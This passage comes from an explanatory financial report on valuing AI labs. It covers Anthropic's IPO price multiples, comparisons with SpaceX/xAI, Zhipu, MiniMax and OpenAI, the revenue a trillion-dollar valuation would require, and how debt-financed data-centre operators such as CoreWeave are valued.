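| Close, 24 November | $81.92 | $1.10tn | $1.47tn | 42 | 11 |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.43tn | $1.92tn | 54 | 14 |
| Close, 3 December | about $121 | $1.62tn | $2.18tn | 62 | 16 |

Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Shao that only 14 of 4,110 American IPOs from 1980 to 2024 had a trailing price-to-sales ratio above 40. The lower ratio of 11 on forecast sales depends on revenue almost quadrupling from the past four quarters' total. If 2027 revenue came to $90 billion instead, the offer price would have been about 17 times sales.

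Cash accounts for about a sixth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its IPO and private placement raised about $118 billion more before fees. Subtracting both leaves about $1.25 trillion for the business itself, ignoring debt, which is 35 times its revenue over the past four quarters. But Anthropic has promised far more than its cash to suppliers of computing capacity, so it probably has little to spare.

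### Why there is no single P/E

Anthropic has no trailing P/E because it reported a loss. According to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the company's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, mostly because of how it accounted for its convertible notes. It would have no P/E even without the effect of the notes, since it also had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the same period.

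An analyst who wants a P/E therefore has to choose a different measure of profit. Adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin on revenue of $16.956 billion. That is $10.2 billion at a yearly rate. A price of $1.5 trillion is 147 times the yearly figure before tax, or 187 times after tax if the company paid the US federal rate of 21%. At the 3 December price, the pre-tax multiple is about 214.

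The multiple also depends on which period is annualized. Adjusted operating profit for the first nine months was $4.1 billion, according to 鲍. That is less than the combined profit for the second and third quarters, so the company must have had an adjusted operating loss of roughly $0.6 billion in the first quarter. Annualizing all nine months instead of the third quarter alone gives a yearly profit of about $5.5 billion and raises the multiple at the offer price from 147 to about 274.

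Leaving out stock pay is questionable, because paying employees in shares reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Donations and stock pay account for the difference between the third quarter's operating loss of $567 million and its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Donations were $2.0 billion, so stock pay was about $1.1 billion. An analyst can treat stock pay as an expense or add the shares that employees will receive to the share count. Using adjusted profit and 13.4 billion shares does neither for awards already granted, and gives a multiple of about 109 at the offer price.

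Anthropic has no forward P/E either. 鲍 reports that Goldman, the lead bank, expects the company's operating loss to reach $40.4 billion in 2027, with no operating profit until 2029. Multiplying the third quarter's adjusted profit by four therefore gives a yearly profit that Goldman doesn't expect in the next two years, at least on the official measure.

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite its reported losses. Goldman expects free cash flow, which also subtracts capital expenditure, to be minus $12.8 billion in the fourth quarter and minus $65.7 billion in 2027. A buyer who treats Anthropic as a profitable company at 147 times earnings is therefore relying on one quarter that came just before a large planned increase in spending.

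Most analysts who recommended the shares in November still thought them cheap. On 25 November, with the shares just below $82, Chittum reported price targets of $120 from Wedbush, $135 from Canaccord Genuity and $150 from Needham. None of these firms underwrote the offering. Nine days later the shares had passed Wedbush's target. Ken Mahoney, who runs an asset management firm, warned investors against buying because too much about the company remained unknown.

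### A lab inside a larger company

SpaceX, which owns the xAI lab, went public in June 2026 at a value of about $1.77 trillion and ended its first day of trading at $2.1 trillion. By 19 November it was worth about $1.95 trillion. That was about 33 times its annualized sales, based on third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion multiplied by four. Anthropic's price-to-sales ratio that day, calculated the same way, was about 26. SpaceX's P/E was about 111, based on its third-quarter net profit of $4.4 billion, also multiplied by four.

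The segment that contains xAI brought in only 52% of SpaceX's revenue, and sales of Grok are just part of that, so SpaceX's higher price-to-sales ratio doesn't mean that investors prefer xAI to Anthropic.

Analysts can try to value the businesses separately by assuming a ratio for one of them. If the AI segment were valued at Anthropic's ratio of 26, it would be worth about $780 billion, and the rest of SpaceX about $1.17 trillion, or 42 times its yearly revenue. If the segment were valued at a ratio of 10, because much of its business is renting out computers, it would be worth about $300 billion and the rest nearly 59 times revenue. Both splits fit the share price, so we can't infer from it what investors would pay for xAI alone.

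### The Chinese labs in Hong Kong

Two Chinese labs went public before Anthropic, both in Hong Kong and on a far smaller scale. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, listed on 8 January 2026 at a value of about $6.6 billion. MiniMax, which makes language and video models and companion apps, listed the next day at about $6.5 billion. In 2024, the last full year for which figures were then available, Zhipu's revenue was about $44 million and MiniMax's about $31 million, so their offer prices valued the companies at roughly 150 and 210 times annual sales. Both made large losses.

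Those ratios are several times Anthropic's, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because they use year-old revenue that was growing quickly. By the same measure, Anthropic's offer price valued it at about 325 times its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Both Chinese companies' shares rose steeply in the weeks after they listed, so the offer multiples are a poor guide to what investors pay for them in December 2026.

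### OpenAI and privately negotiated prices

A funding round that closed in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the money raised, about 65 times its 2025 revenue. Dina reports that OpenAI is raising another $30 billion in what should be its last private round before its IPO.

A private valuation comes from one negotiation between the company and a few investors. The company chooses when to raise money and whom to ask, and investors who think the price is too high stay away. In a public market, those investors can sell shares they own, or borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A chip maker or cloud company that invests privately in a lab it supplies may also accept a higher price because the lab will spend some of the money on the supplier's products.

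New private investors usually receive preferred stock, which can entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If an investor pays $10 billion for a tenth of a company on those terms, the headline valuation is $100 billion. If a buyer later buys the company for $40 billion, the investor still recovers the full $10 billion and the other shareholders divide the remaining $30 billion. The headline valuation is calculated as if every share had this protection, so it overstates the company's value.

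Private valuations also make companies' values look steadier than they are, because they change only when there is a new deal. Anthropic's private valuation stayed at $965 billion from late May until it went public, although its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Once trading began, its market value changed by hundreds of billions of dollars within days. OpenAI's value probably changed during those weeks too, but there was no deal to measure it.

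Even Anthropic's offer price was negotiated. The company and its banks set it after asking large investors how much they would buy, and those investors paid 26% less than the people who bought at the first trade a day later. At the first day's close, the 1.127 billion shares in the offering were worth about $16 billion more than their buyers had paid. Anthropic and the selling shareholders gave up that amount by pricing the shares below what buyers were briefly willing to pay, although five days later the market price was lower than the offer.

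### What a share gives its owner

A share in Anthropic gives its owner a claim on the company's future profits but very little control over how it earns them. Mowshowitz expects no dividends, so for now shareholders can make money only by selling their shares for more than they paid.

The Class F share held by Anthropic's founders carries a majority of the votes on most matters, so on those matters the founders can outvote all public shareholders combined. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the board, according to the company's registration statement. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The founders control the vote for the remaining directors, so public shareholders can't elect anyone to the board without the support of the founders or the trust. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the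 trust, and that the trust gains power once enough founders leave.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. According to its registration statement, they have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company can also spend money on safety if they think it helps the business in the long run, but Anthropic's directors have more room to spend on safety that doesn't help the business.

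In the private placement, seven large companies paid $83 each for non-voting Class N shares, on the same terms as buyers of voting shares. This suggests that the votes themselves are worth almost nothing to investors. The evidence is limited because Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The equal price also can't show how much the founders' control lowers the price of both classes.

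### The freedom to slow down

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Rijo, it also expects that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of AI greatly accelerating progress. These warnings matter for the share price because a company that takes them seriously might delay or withhold a profitable product.

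Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. The company also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

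The shares rose 15.86% that day, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). This doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares were already rebounding from the previous week's low and had gained 10.98% on the trading day before the announcement. The delay may even have made the rise smaller.

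A short delay should also have little direct effect on the share price. If every future profit arrived six weeks later and investors required a 9% return, the shares would lose about 1% of their value, or $19 billion for a company worth $1.9 trillion. Anthropic's shares moved by much more than 1% on most of the days described above, so a rational reaction to the delay would have been impossible to detect.

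A delay would cost much more if it let rivals take customers permanently. In the earlier example of a company growing 15% a year, cutting the fast phase from ten years to five reduced the share price by 29%. The rise on 30 November suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to cause a loss that large, but it is little evidence of how they would react to a pause of a year or more.

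## What profits would justify a trillion-dollar price for an AI lab?

Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to report no operating profit until 2029, so investors who valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November 2026 were paying for profits still years away. Nobody knows how large those profits will be, but an investor can work backwards from the price to find how large they would have to be to justify it.

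### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and the company pays no dividends. The calculation takes four steps.

1. In ten years, $1.5 trillion growing at 10% a year becomes $3.89 trillion. Anthropic has to be worth that much in late 2036 for shareholders to get the return they want.
2. If investors then pay 20 times yearly profit, the company needs a profit of about $195 billion.
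3. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit after all costs and tax (a net margin of 25%), it needs revenue of about $778 billion.
4. Its revenue over the past four quarters was $35.3 billion, so it has to grow by about 36% a year for ten years.

With r for the required return and n for the number of years, the first three steps are

Revenue needed = price × (1 + r)ⁿ / (final P/E × net margin)

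Few companies have ever earned profits this large. Nvidia made a profit of $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026), so Anthropic's profit would have to be about 60% higher than Nvidia's.

The final P/E and the margin are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on both. The table shows the revenue needed in ten years, with the yearly growth rate in brackets.

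| Final P/E | Profit needed | Revenue at 15% margin | Revenue at 25% margin | Revenue at 35% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $389bn | $2,594bn (54%) | $1,556bn (46%) | $1,112bn (41%) |
| 15 | $259bn | $1,729bn (48%) | $1,037bn (40%) | $741bn (36%) |
| 20 | $195bn | $1,297bn (43%) | $778bn (36%) | $556bn (32%) |
| 25 | $156bn | $1,037bn (40%) | $622bn (33%) | $445bn (29%) |

Investors who want a 10% annual return would pay 10 times earnings for a company whose new investments no longer add value. Using a final P/E of 20 instead of 10 means assuming that investors in 2036 will still expect many years of profitable growth.

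If Anthropic increases its share count by 2% a year, today's shareholders will own a shrinking part of the company, so it will have to be worth $4.74 trillion for them to earn 10%. At a P/E of 20 and a 25% margin, that takes revenue of $949 billion, compared with $778 billion if no new shares are issued. If the margin already counts employees' stock pay as an expense, only shares sold to raise money need this adjustment.

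The price matters too, of course. At the 3 December close, when Anthropic was worth about $2.18 trillion, the revenue needed was $1.13 trillion.

The required growth rate is lower from a more recent starting point. If we start from third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, about $68 billion, revenue would have to grow 28% a year instead of 36%. If revenue reaches $136 billion in 2027, as Goldman forecasts, it would then have to grow 21% a year for the next nine years.

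Cape Fear Advisors calculated how much a buyer's return depends on Anthropic's revenue next year, assuming a price of $2 trillion and long-run growth as fast as Alphabet's in its best decade. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. If it is $82 billion, the buyer earns only 2.2% to 4.5%, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. The firm got the $82 billion figure by assuming that growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter. That figure now looks too low, because Anthropic's run-rate revenue had already reached about $81 billion in October. Revenue would have to almost stop growing for next year's total to be $82 billion.

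### What the published valuations assume

Aswath Damodaran works backwards from a rumoured $2 trillion price for Anthropic in the slides for an August 2026 post, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*. With an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a required return of 10%, Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The formula above, with a final P/E of 20, gives only $865 billion for the ten-year case. Damodaran's higher figure implies a final P/E of about 14, which is more typical of a mature company.

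After Anthropic published its prospectus, Damodaran worked forwards from a forecast and valued the company at $1.48 trillion. According to 智通财经's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), the valuation assumes revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74%. It also assumes that each dollar of new investment adds three dollars of yearly revenue. If the company paid 25% tax, its 2036 profit would be about $206 billion. If its price grew at 9.74% a year, it would reach $3.75 trillion by then, or 18 times that profit, which is close to the result in the worked example.

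Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. He compared reading the prospectus to using a kindergarten pupil's report card to decide how much to save for university. In early December, 财联社's *专家警示：AI龙头明年迎来“现实检验”* (2026) reported his warning that Anthropic and OpenAI would face a "reality check" on their finances and valuations the following year.

*Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026), from the research firm Morningstar, describes three cases. In the base case, revenue grows 47% a year for five years. Khan expects existing customers to use Claude for more automated work, many other companies to sign up, and Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to bring in further sales. In the optimistic case, large companies adopt Claude quickly, and Anthropic takes market share from OpenAI, Google and open models. In the pessimistic case, companies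 find it too costly and risky to replace their current ways of working, and the models improve more slowly.

Morningstar's price-to-sales ratios on 2027 revenue, 13 in the base case and 26 in the optimistic case, imply lower revenue in the optimistic case (about $115 billion) than in the base case (about $131 billion). Because these figures are inconsistent, the growth rates are a better guide to how the cases differ. Khan (2026), in *Anthropic*, kept the base-case estimate on the first day of trading, when the closing share price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

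The next table puts these valuations and the brokers' price targets on one scale. Its last column shows the revenue Anthropic would need ten years later, assuming a 10% return, a final P/E of 20 and a 25% margin. These assumptions are not the forecasters' own. The brokers' values are based on 18 billion shares.

| Forecaster | Value | What the forecaster expects | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
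| Morningstar, pessimistic | $0.5tn | Revenue grows 22% a year for five years | $0.26tn |
| Damodaran | $1.48tn | Revenue near $1tn in 2036 | $0.77tn |
| Morningstar, base | $1.7tn | Revenue grows 47% a year for five years | $0.88tn |
| Wedbush, $120 a share | $2.16tn | AI does a meaningful share of knowledge work, with adoption still early | $1.12tn |
| Canaccord Genuity, $135 | $2.43tn | Anthropic could become one of the most important suppliers of business technology | $1.26tn |
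| Needham, $150 | $2.70tn | Revenue grows 156% in 2027 as companies adopt coding agents | $1.40tn |
| Morningstar, optimistic | $3tn | Revenue grows more than 60% a year for five years | $1.56tn |

On these assumptions, Needham's target requires almost as much revenue as Damodaran's best case. Counting 13.4 billion shares instead would lower the required revenue to about $1.04 trillion. In Chittum's report, the three brokers give reasons based on demand and growth, with little about margins or how long growth will last.

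None of the forecasters in the table helped sell Anthropic's shares, although brokers earn commissions when clients trade. Goldman, which is not in the table, did help sell them, and it forecasts revenue of $442 billion in 2029. If that forecast came true, revenue would need to grow only about 8% a year to reach $778 billion by 2036. But to reach $442 billion, revenue would have to more than double in one year from Anthropic's own forecast for 2028.

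The banks and investors who set the price used a much shorter method. They applied revenue multiples to the 2028 forecast, Wang reported for Reuters in August in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. A value of $1.5 trillion is about 7.7 times $195 billion, the middle of that forecast. The calculator in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) adds a profit margin to this approach. At a 25% margin, 2028 profit would be about $49 billion, and $1.5 trillion is 31 times that. The multiple is this high because most of the growth needed to justify the price comes after 2028.

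Jay Ritter, the IPO researcher, has a simpler test. He told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion needs a path to yearly after-tax profits of at least $100 billion, which only a handful of companies have ever earned. Whether $100 billion is enough depends on how soon the company earns it. At a P/E of 20, that profit supports a value of $2 trillion. A $1.4 trillion valuation growing at 10% a year would reach $2 trillion in less than four years. If the company took ten years to earn $100 billion a year, investors would then have to pay 36 times earnings to sustain that growth. Ritter's figure is therefore a minimum, and it would be too low for a slow-growing Anthropic.

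The higher the return investors require, the more revenue a company needs to justify its price. In a piece published by the brokerage Webull, Chan Ahn estimates that a company priced at $2 trillion would need revenue of $725 billion by 2036 to return 10% a year, or $950 billion to return 13%. Ahn assumes that a quarter of revenue becomes free cash flow and that investors will pay 25 times that cash flow.

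Phalippou (2026) argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. This is a strong objection to treating $1.48 trillion or $1.7 trillion as a measurement, but a weaker one to working backwards from a price to the revenue it would require, which doesn't need a forecast. An investor who doubts that any AI lab can reach $778 billion of revenue can reject the price without knowing what the revenue will be.

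### Compute contracts as a claim on future revenue

The *Financial Times* started from Anthropic's compute commitments instead of its share price. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the newspaper's calculation that Anthropic needs $602 billion in yearly revenue to earn a 20% after-tax return on $900.9 billion of future purchases and leases. That return would be $180 billion, which implies a net margin of about 30%. Ken Mahoney, the asset manager who advised against buying the shares, cited this estimate to Chittum.

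The $180 billion is close to the $195 billion in the worked example, but the two figures measure different things. The *Financial Times* calculation treats the commitments as money that Anthropic invested and must earn a return on. But much of the money is rent for chips and buildings owned by other companies, which earn their own return from that rent. Anthropic deducts the rent as a cost before it reports any profit, so requiring a 20% return on these payments is too strict, except where Anthropic will own the equipment.

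The payments also stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and that most of the longer-term payments come after 2030. The payments average about $47 billion a year. If compute took half of revenue, roughly its share in mid-2026, Anthropic would need average annual revenue of about $93 billion to afford the existing contracts. That is far below $602 billion and not much above the October run rate. But Anthropic will have to sign more contracts to grow as its share price implies.

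The next few years are riskier than the average suggests. The $69.8 billion Anthropic is due to pay by September 2027 is about half of the $136 billion of revenue that Goldman expects in 2027, but 86% of revenue if sales stay at October's pace. Morningstar's pessimistic case implies 2027 revenue of about $83 billion, almost the same as that pace. Anthropic would still owe most of the payments, so a year of weak sales could quickly lead to a large loss.

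Anthropic might then have to borrow. *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) gives its bond rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, and Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told Shao that debt would be expensive for the company. But Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash to draw on after its IPO.

Optimists say the greater danger may be too little compute. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites an analysis by the technology publication The Information suggesting that each server Anthropic switches on sooner could be extremely profitable. Anthropic normally orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for capacity bought at short notice, which made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter. If long-term contracts had made that capacity a third cheaper, for example, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin would have been about 25% instead of 15%.

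Parekh puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, rising to more than 15 in 2028. If all 5 gigawatts were running in the third quarter, each brought in about $13.6 billion a year. At that rate, 15 gigawatts would bring in about $204 billion, close to Anthropic's forecast for 2028. To reach revenue of $778 billion, Anthropic would need either about 57 gigawatts at the same rate or much more revenue from each gigawatt.

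### Can a lab keep a quarter of its revenue?

A 25% net margin requires an operating margin of about 32% if the company pays tax at the US federal rate of 21%. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was about 8% after deducting stock pay but ignoring the unusual donations.

The profit on serving customers is already high. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at Theory Ventures, told Shao that Anthropic's figures imply a gross margin of 85%, meaning it spends 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. But it spent 58 cents of each dollar on compute and infrastructure, so at least 43 cents went to computing that did not serve customers, mainly training and research.

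If all the improvement came from that spending, it would have to fall from 43 cents to about 20 cents of each dollar. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second. With a 25% net margin, the figure would be about $2.90.

Anthropic could earn profits that large without cutting its research, as long as revenue grew faster than research spending. It did until the middle of 2026. Damodaran notes that compute costs fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, although the share rose again in the third quarter.

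Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also sees good reasons for the spending. Hutcheson told Shao that Anthropic combined "very strong growth, high gross margins" with heavy investment in research. A lab can charge premium prices for frontier models and can also use them to train and run its other models more cheaply. On this view, training is like investing in a new factory, and today's operating margin understates how profitable the business could become.

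A factory lasts for years, however. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models that Anthropic released in the six months to September earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If customers keep moving to new models this quickly, a lab that stops training will soon lose sales, so most of the 43 cents is an ordinary cost of staying in business. Hutcheson's comments support the high gross margin but don't show how much training a mature lab will need.

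### Where the forecasters disagree

*3 Key Questions Anthropic IPO Investors Should Ask* (Hawthorne, 2026) frames the debate around whether businesses keep adopting Anthropic's products, whether its models improve enough to open new markets, and whether it can capture the value it creates. All three affect future revenue, which is where the published estimates differ most. The highest revenue in Damodaran's range is 7.5 times the lowest, while final multiples in the calculations above range from about 14 to 25 and margins for Anthropic from 25% to 30%, though some of those margins are before tax.

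That range of revenue alone can account for most of the disagreement about value. With a 25% profit margin, a final P/E of 20 and a 10% annual return, revenue of $200 billion in ten years supports a price of $0.39 trillion today, and revenue of $1.5 trillion supports $2.9 trillion. Morningstar's three cases produce nearly the same range of values, from $0.5 trillion to $3 trillion.

The potential market looks large enough to support the optimists' case, but its size isn't a forecast of what a lab will earn. Anthropic's prospectus values knowledge workers' labour at more than $40 trillion a year, and $778 billion is about 2% of that. The $40 trillion is the world's total wages for such work. Fortune (2026) explains that a total addressable market is what a company could theoretically earn with 100% of the market. Damodaran called a similar estimate of $22 trillion for xAI "more hallucination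 than estimate".

Customers' budgets are a better guide. Khan reports that large American companies which spend more than $100,000 on Claude devote less than 0.1% of their total spending to it. The revenue needed is 22 times today's level, and if that share rose by the same multiple, it would be at most about 2%. Companies could afford this if AI did enough useful work. But Damodaran warns that they may cut AI spending in bad times, and five customers account for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

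Damodaran estimates that AI product and service companies would need $5 trillion of combined yearly revenue in ten years, at a 20% margin, to justify a combined value of $5 trillion. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) report that several independent estimates of the extra revenue needed to justify the industry's investment fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion a year by 2030, five to six times what companies now earn from AI. The two economists consider AI a bubble but accept that the industry may eventually reach this level of revenue.

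As prices fall, AI labs earn less revenue from the same usage. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing down the price of using AI by 30% to 50% a year. If Anthropic's prices fell 40% a year, usage would have to grow about 2.3-fold each year, or roughly 3,600-fold over ten years, for revenue to grow by 36% a year. This is less alarming if costs fall equally fast, because people also find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper. Falling prices hurt profit when rivals force them down faster than a lab can lower its costs. Damodaran reports that some businesses moved to cheaper open models in the third quarter.

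Morningstar expects Anthropic to resist this pressure. *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026) argues that businesses have paid extra for the best software for more than two decades and will do the same for the best models. Products for particular professions, such as Claude Code for programmers, should also make customers less likely to leave. Khan is confident that Anthropic can earn unusually high returns on its capital for the next ten years. Damodaran's August slides allow for both outcomes. Customised premium products would keep their pricing power, while sellers of basic AI would compete to have the lowest costs.

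How long a lab's lead lasts is probably the most important of these disagreements, because it affects the margin and the final P/E as well as revenue. If rivals catch up, and Anthropic earns a 15% margin and investors in 2036 pay 15 times its profit, it would need revenue of $1.73 trillion to justify a price of $1.5 trillion today. If its lead lasts, and it earns a 35% margin and trades at a P/E of 25, it would need only $445 billion. A lab without a lead would need almost four times as much revenue, and would have to win it from customers who had equally good alternatives.

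## How are data-centre operators valued?

AI labs' spending on compute is revenue for data-centre operators. Many operators have sold their capacity years ahead, so their sales are easier to forecast than a lab's. But they borrow heavily to buy equipment, and interest and depreciation can use up all their revenue. Analysts therefore value neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius on EV/sales and EV/EBITDA instead of P/E.

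### Borrow, buy, rent out, repay

A neocloud typically signs a customer for several years, borrows against that contract, buys chips with the loan, and repays the loan from the customer's payments before the chips lose their value.

Suppose an operator borrows $100 million at 10% a year to buy chips and the equipment around them. A customer pays $40 million a year for five years. Power, space and staff cost $12 million a year, leaving $28 million. Repaying the loan with interest in five equal annual instalments takes $26.4 million a year. The owners keep the remaining $1.6 million a year, or about $8 million over the contract, and still have the chips, which are then five years old.

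Much of the owners' return therefore depends on what the chips earn after the contract ends. If a new customer pays half the old rent, the chips bring in $8 million a year after running costs, as much as the owners received in total over the first five years. If nobody will pay more than the $12 million a year it costs to run the chips, they aren't worth running. The interest rate matters just as much, because above about 12.4% the rent can't repay the loan within five years.

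CoreWeave's contracts usually run for one to six years, according to extracts from its accounts in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an anonymous guide. Most are "take-or-pay", so the customer must pay whether or not it uses the computers. Such committed contracts brought in 98% of revenue in 2025, and customers often pay partly in advance.

For its largest loans, CoreWeave puts the chips and the customer contracts into a separate subsidiary, which pledges them to the lenders. Customers' payments go first to running costs and loan instalments, and the parent company gets the rest. The first of these loans, from 2023, cost about 15% a year. By March 2026, CoreWeave could borrow $8.5 billion this way, with an investment-grade rating and a fixed rate of about 5.9%.

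CoreWeave's rental income has not yet covered its debt repayments. In 2025 it repaid $3.4 billion, but its operations generated only $3.1 billion after interest, so it needed outside money even before it bought any new chips.

### Healthy EBITDA, negative profit

For the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported adjusted EBITDA of $1.51 billion on revenue of $2.575 billion, a margin of 59%, and a net loss of $626 million. Adjusted EBITDA excludes depreciation of chips and other assets, which was $1.393 billion, or 54% of revenue, and net interest, which was another 25%. Together these two costs were 79% of revenue, more than the 59% margin could cover. Employees' stock pay and tax increased the loss, and $125 million of other income reduced it.

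| CoreWeave, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,575m | $3,661m |
| Operating profit | –$49m | $207m |
| Net interest | $640m | $846m |
| Net loss | $626m | $709m |
| Contracted future revenue at quarter's end | about $104bn | about $132.5bn |

The result before tax and other items improved in the third quarter, although the net loss grew. Operating profit rose by $256 million and interest by $206 million, so the shortfall between them narrowed from $689 million to $639 million. The net loss grew because tax and other items together reduced it by $63 million in the second quarter but increased it by about $70 million in the third.

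CoreWeave's own forecasts point to another loss in the fourth quarter. The company expects adjusted operating profit of at most $1.375 billion for the year (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It earned $149 million in the first half and at least $366 million in the third quarter, when the adjusted margin reached double digits. That leaves at most about $860 million for the fourth quarter, which is less than the $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion of interest the company expects, according to EconoTimes.

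EBITDA also leaves out what CoreWeave spends on property and equipment. In the second quarter the company spent $6.4 billion on these, more than four times its EBITDA. Most of that spending was for growth rather than replacement, so subtracting all of it would understate the company's earnings.

### What debt does to the shares

Suppose a data-centre business is worth 100 and owes 60, so its shares are worth 40. If the value of the business falls 10% to 90, it still owes 60, which leaves the shares worth 30, or 25% less. A 10% rise would give shareholders a 25% gain. Debt multiplies the percentage change by the value of the business divided by the value of the shares, here 100/40, or 2.5.

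If this business has EBITDA of 8, its EV/EBITDA is 12.5. After depreciation of 5 and interest of 4, it loses 1 a year, so it has no P/E. If investors pay only 10 times EBITDA, the business is worth 80 and the shares lose half their value. At 7.5 times EBITDA, the business is worth 60, the same as its debt, so nothing is left for shareholders even though EBITDA hasn't changed.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in the month before its November results. If debt made up half of the company's enterprise value before the fall, a 20% drop in enterprise value would be enough to cut the value of its shares by 40%.

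CoreWeave's share price moves so much that a single multiple soon goes out of date, so the next table shows its multiples at several share prices. It uses 558 million shares (implied by the third-quarter loss per share), end-September debt of $46.9 billion and June's cash of $5.5 billion. Sales and EBITDA are third-quarter figures multiplied by four, assuming the EBITDA margin stayed at 59%.

| Share price | Market capitalisation | Enterprise value | EV/sales | EV/EBITDA | Shareholders' part |
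|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $28bn | $69bn | 4.7 | 8.1 | 40% |
| $75 | $42bn | $83bn | 5.7 | 9.7 | 50% |
| $100 | $56bn | $97bn | 6.6 | 11.3 | 57% |
| $150 | $84bn | $125bn | 8.5 | 14.5 | 67% |

If CoreWeave's share price doubled from $50 to $100, its price-to-sales ratio would also double, from 1.9 to 3.8. Its ratio of enterprise value to sales (EV/sales) would rise by only 40%, because enterprise value includes debt, which would stay the same. For comparison, Nvidia paid $87.20 a share when it invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026.

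The choice of sales figure matters even more. CoreWeave's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $1.57 billion, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026), so its sales over the past four quarters were about $9.9 billion. At $100 a share, EV is 9.8 times those sales, but only 4.7 times the annual sales pace of $20 billion to $21 billion that the company expects to reach by the end of December. The lower ratio makes CoreWeave look too cheap, because it combines December's sales with September's debt. Much of the expected growth depends on the $23 billion to $25 billion that CoreWeave planned to spend on equipment in the second half of the year.

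Enterprise value also leaves out some of what CoreWeave owes. In June the company had $16.3 billion of lease liabilities, mostly for data centres it rents. Leaving these out is consistent when enterprise value is compared with EBITDA, because CoreWeave deducts most of this rent before calculating EBITDA. Customers had also paid the company $9.7 billion for computing it had not yet delivered. CoreWeave pays no interest on these prepayments, but it still has to deliver the computing, and those customers will pay less cash later.

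### How much is contracted revenue worth?

Operators with large losses often point investors to their backlog, the amount that customers have contracted to pay in future years. CoreWeave's backlog almost doubled in nine months, from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion. This figure includes the company's firm obligations to deliver computing and other amounts it estimates it will earn from signed contracts. CoreWeave must deliver the capacity before it can earn any of this revenue.

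At the end of 2025, CoreWeave expected to earn 43% of the revenue from its firm obligations within two years, 38% in the two years after that, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. If the $132.5 billion September backlog follows the same schedule, it will bring in about $57 billion in the first two years. At a 10% discount rate, the full backlog would be worth about $104 billion today.

But the backlog is revenue, and most of it will go to running costs and lenders. In the earlier example, the contract adds $200 million to the backlog, of which $60 million goes to running costs and $132 million to lenders. That leaves the owners about $8 million, or 4%, until they find another customer for the chips. A company can therefore have a backlog larger than its enterprise value without being cheap.

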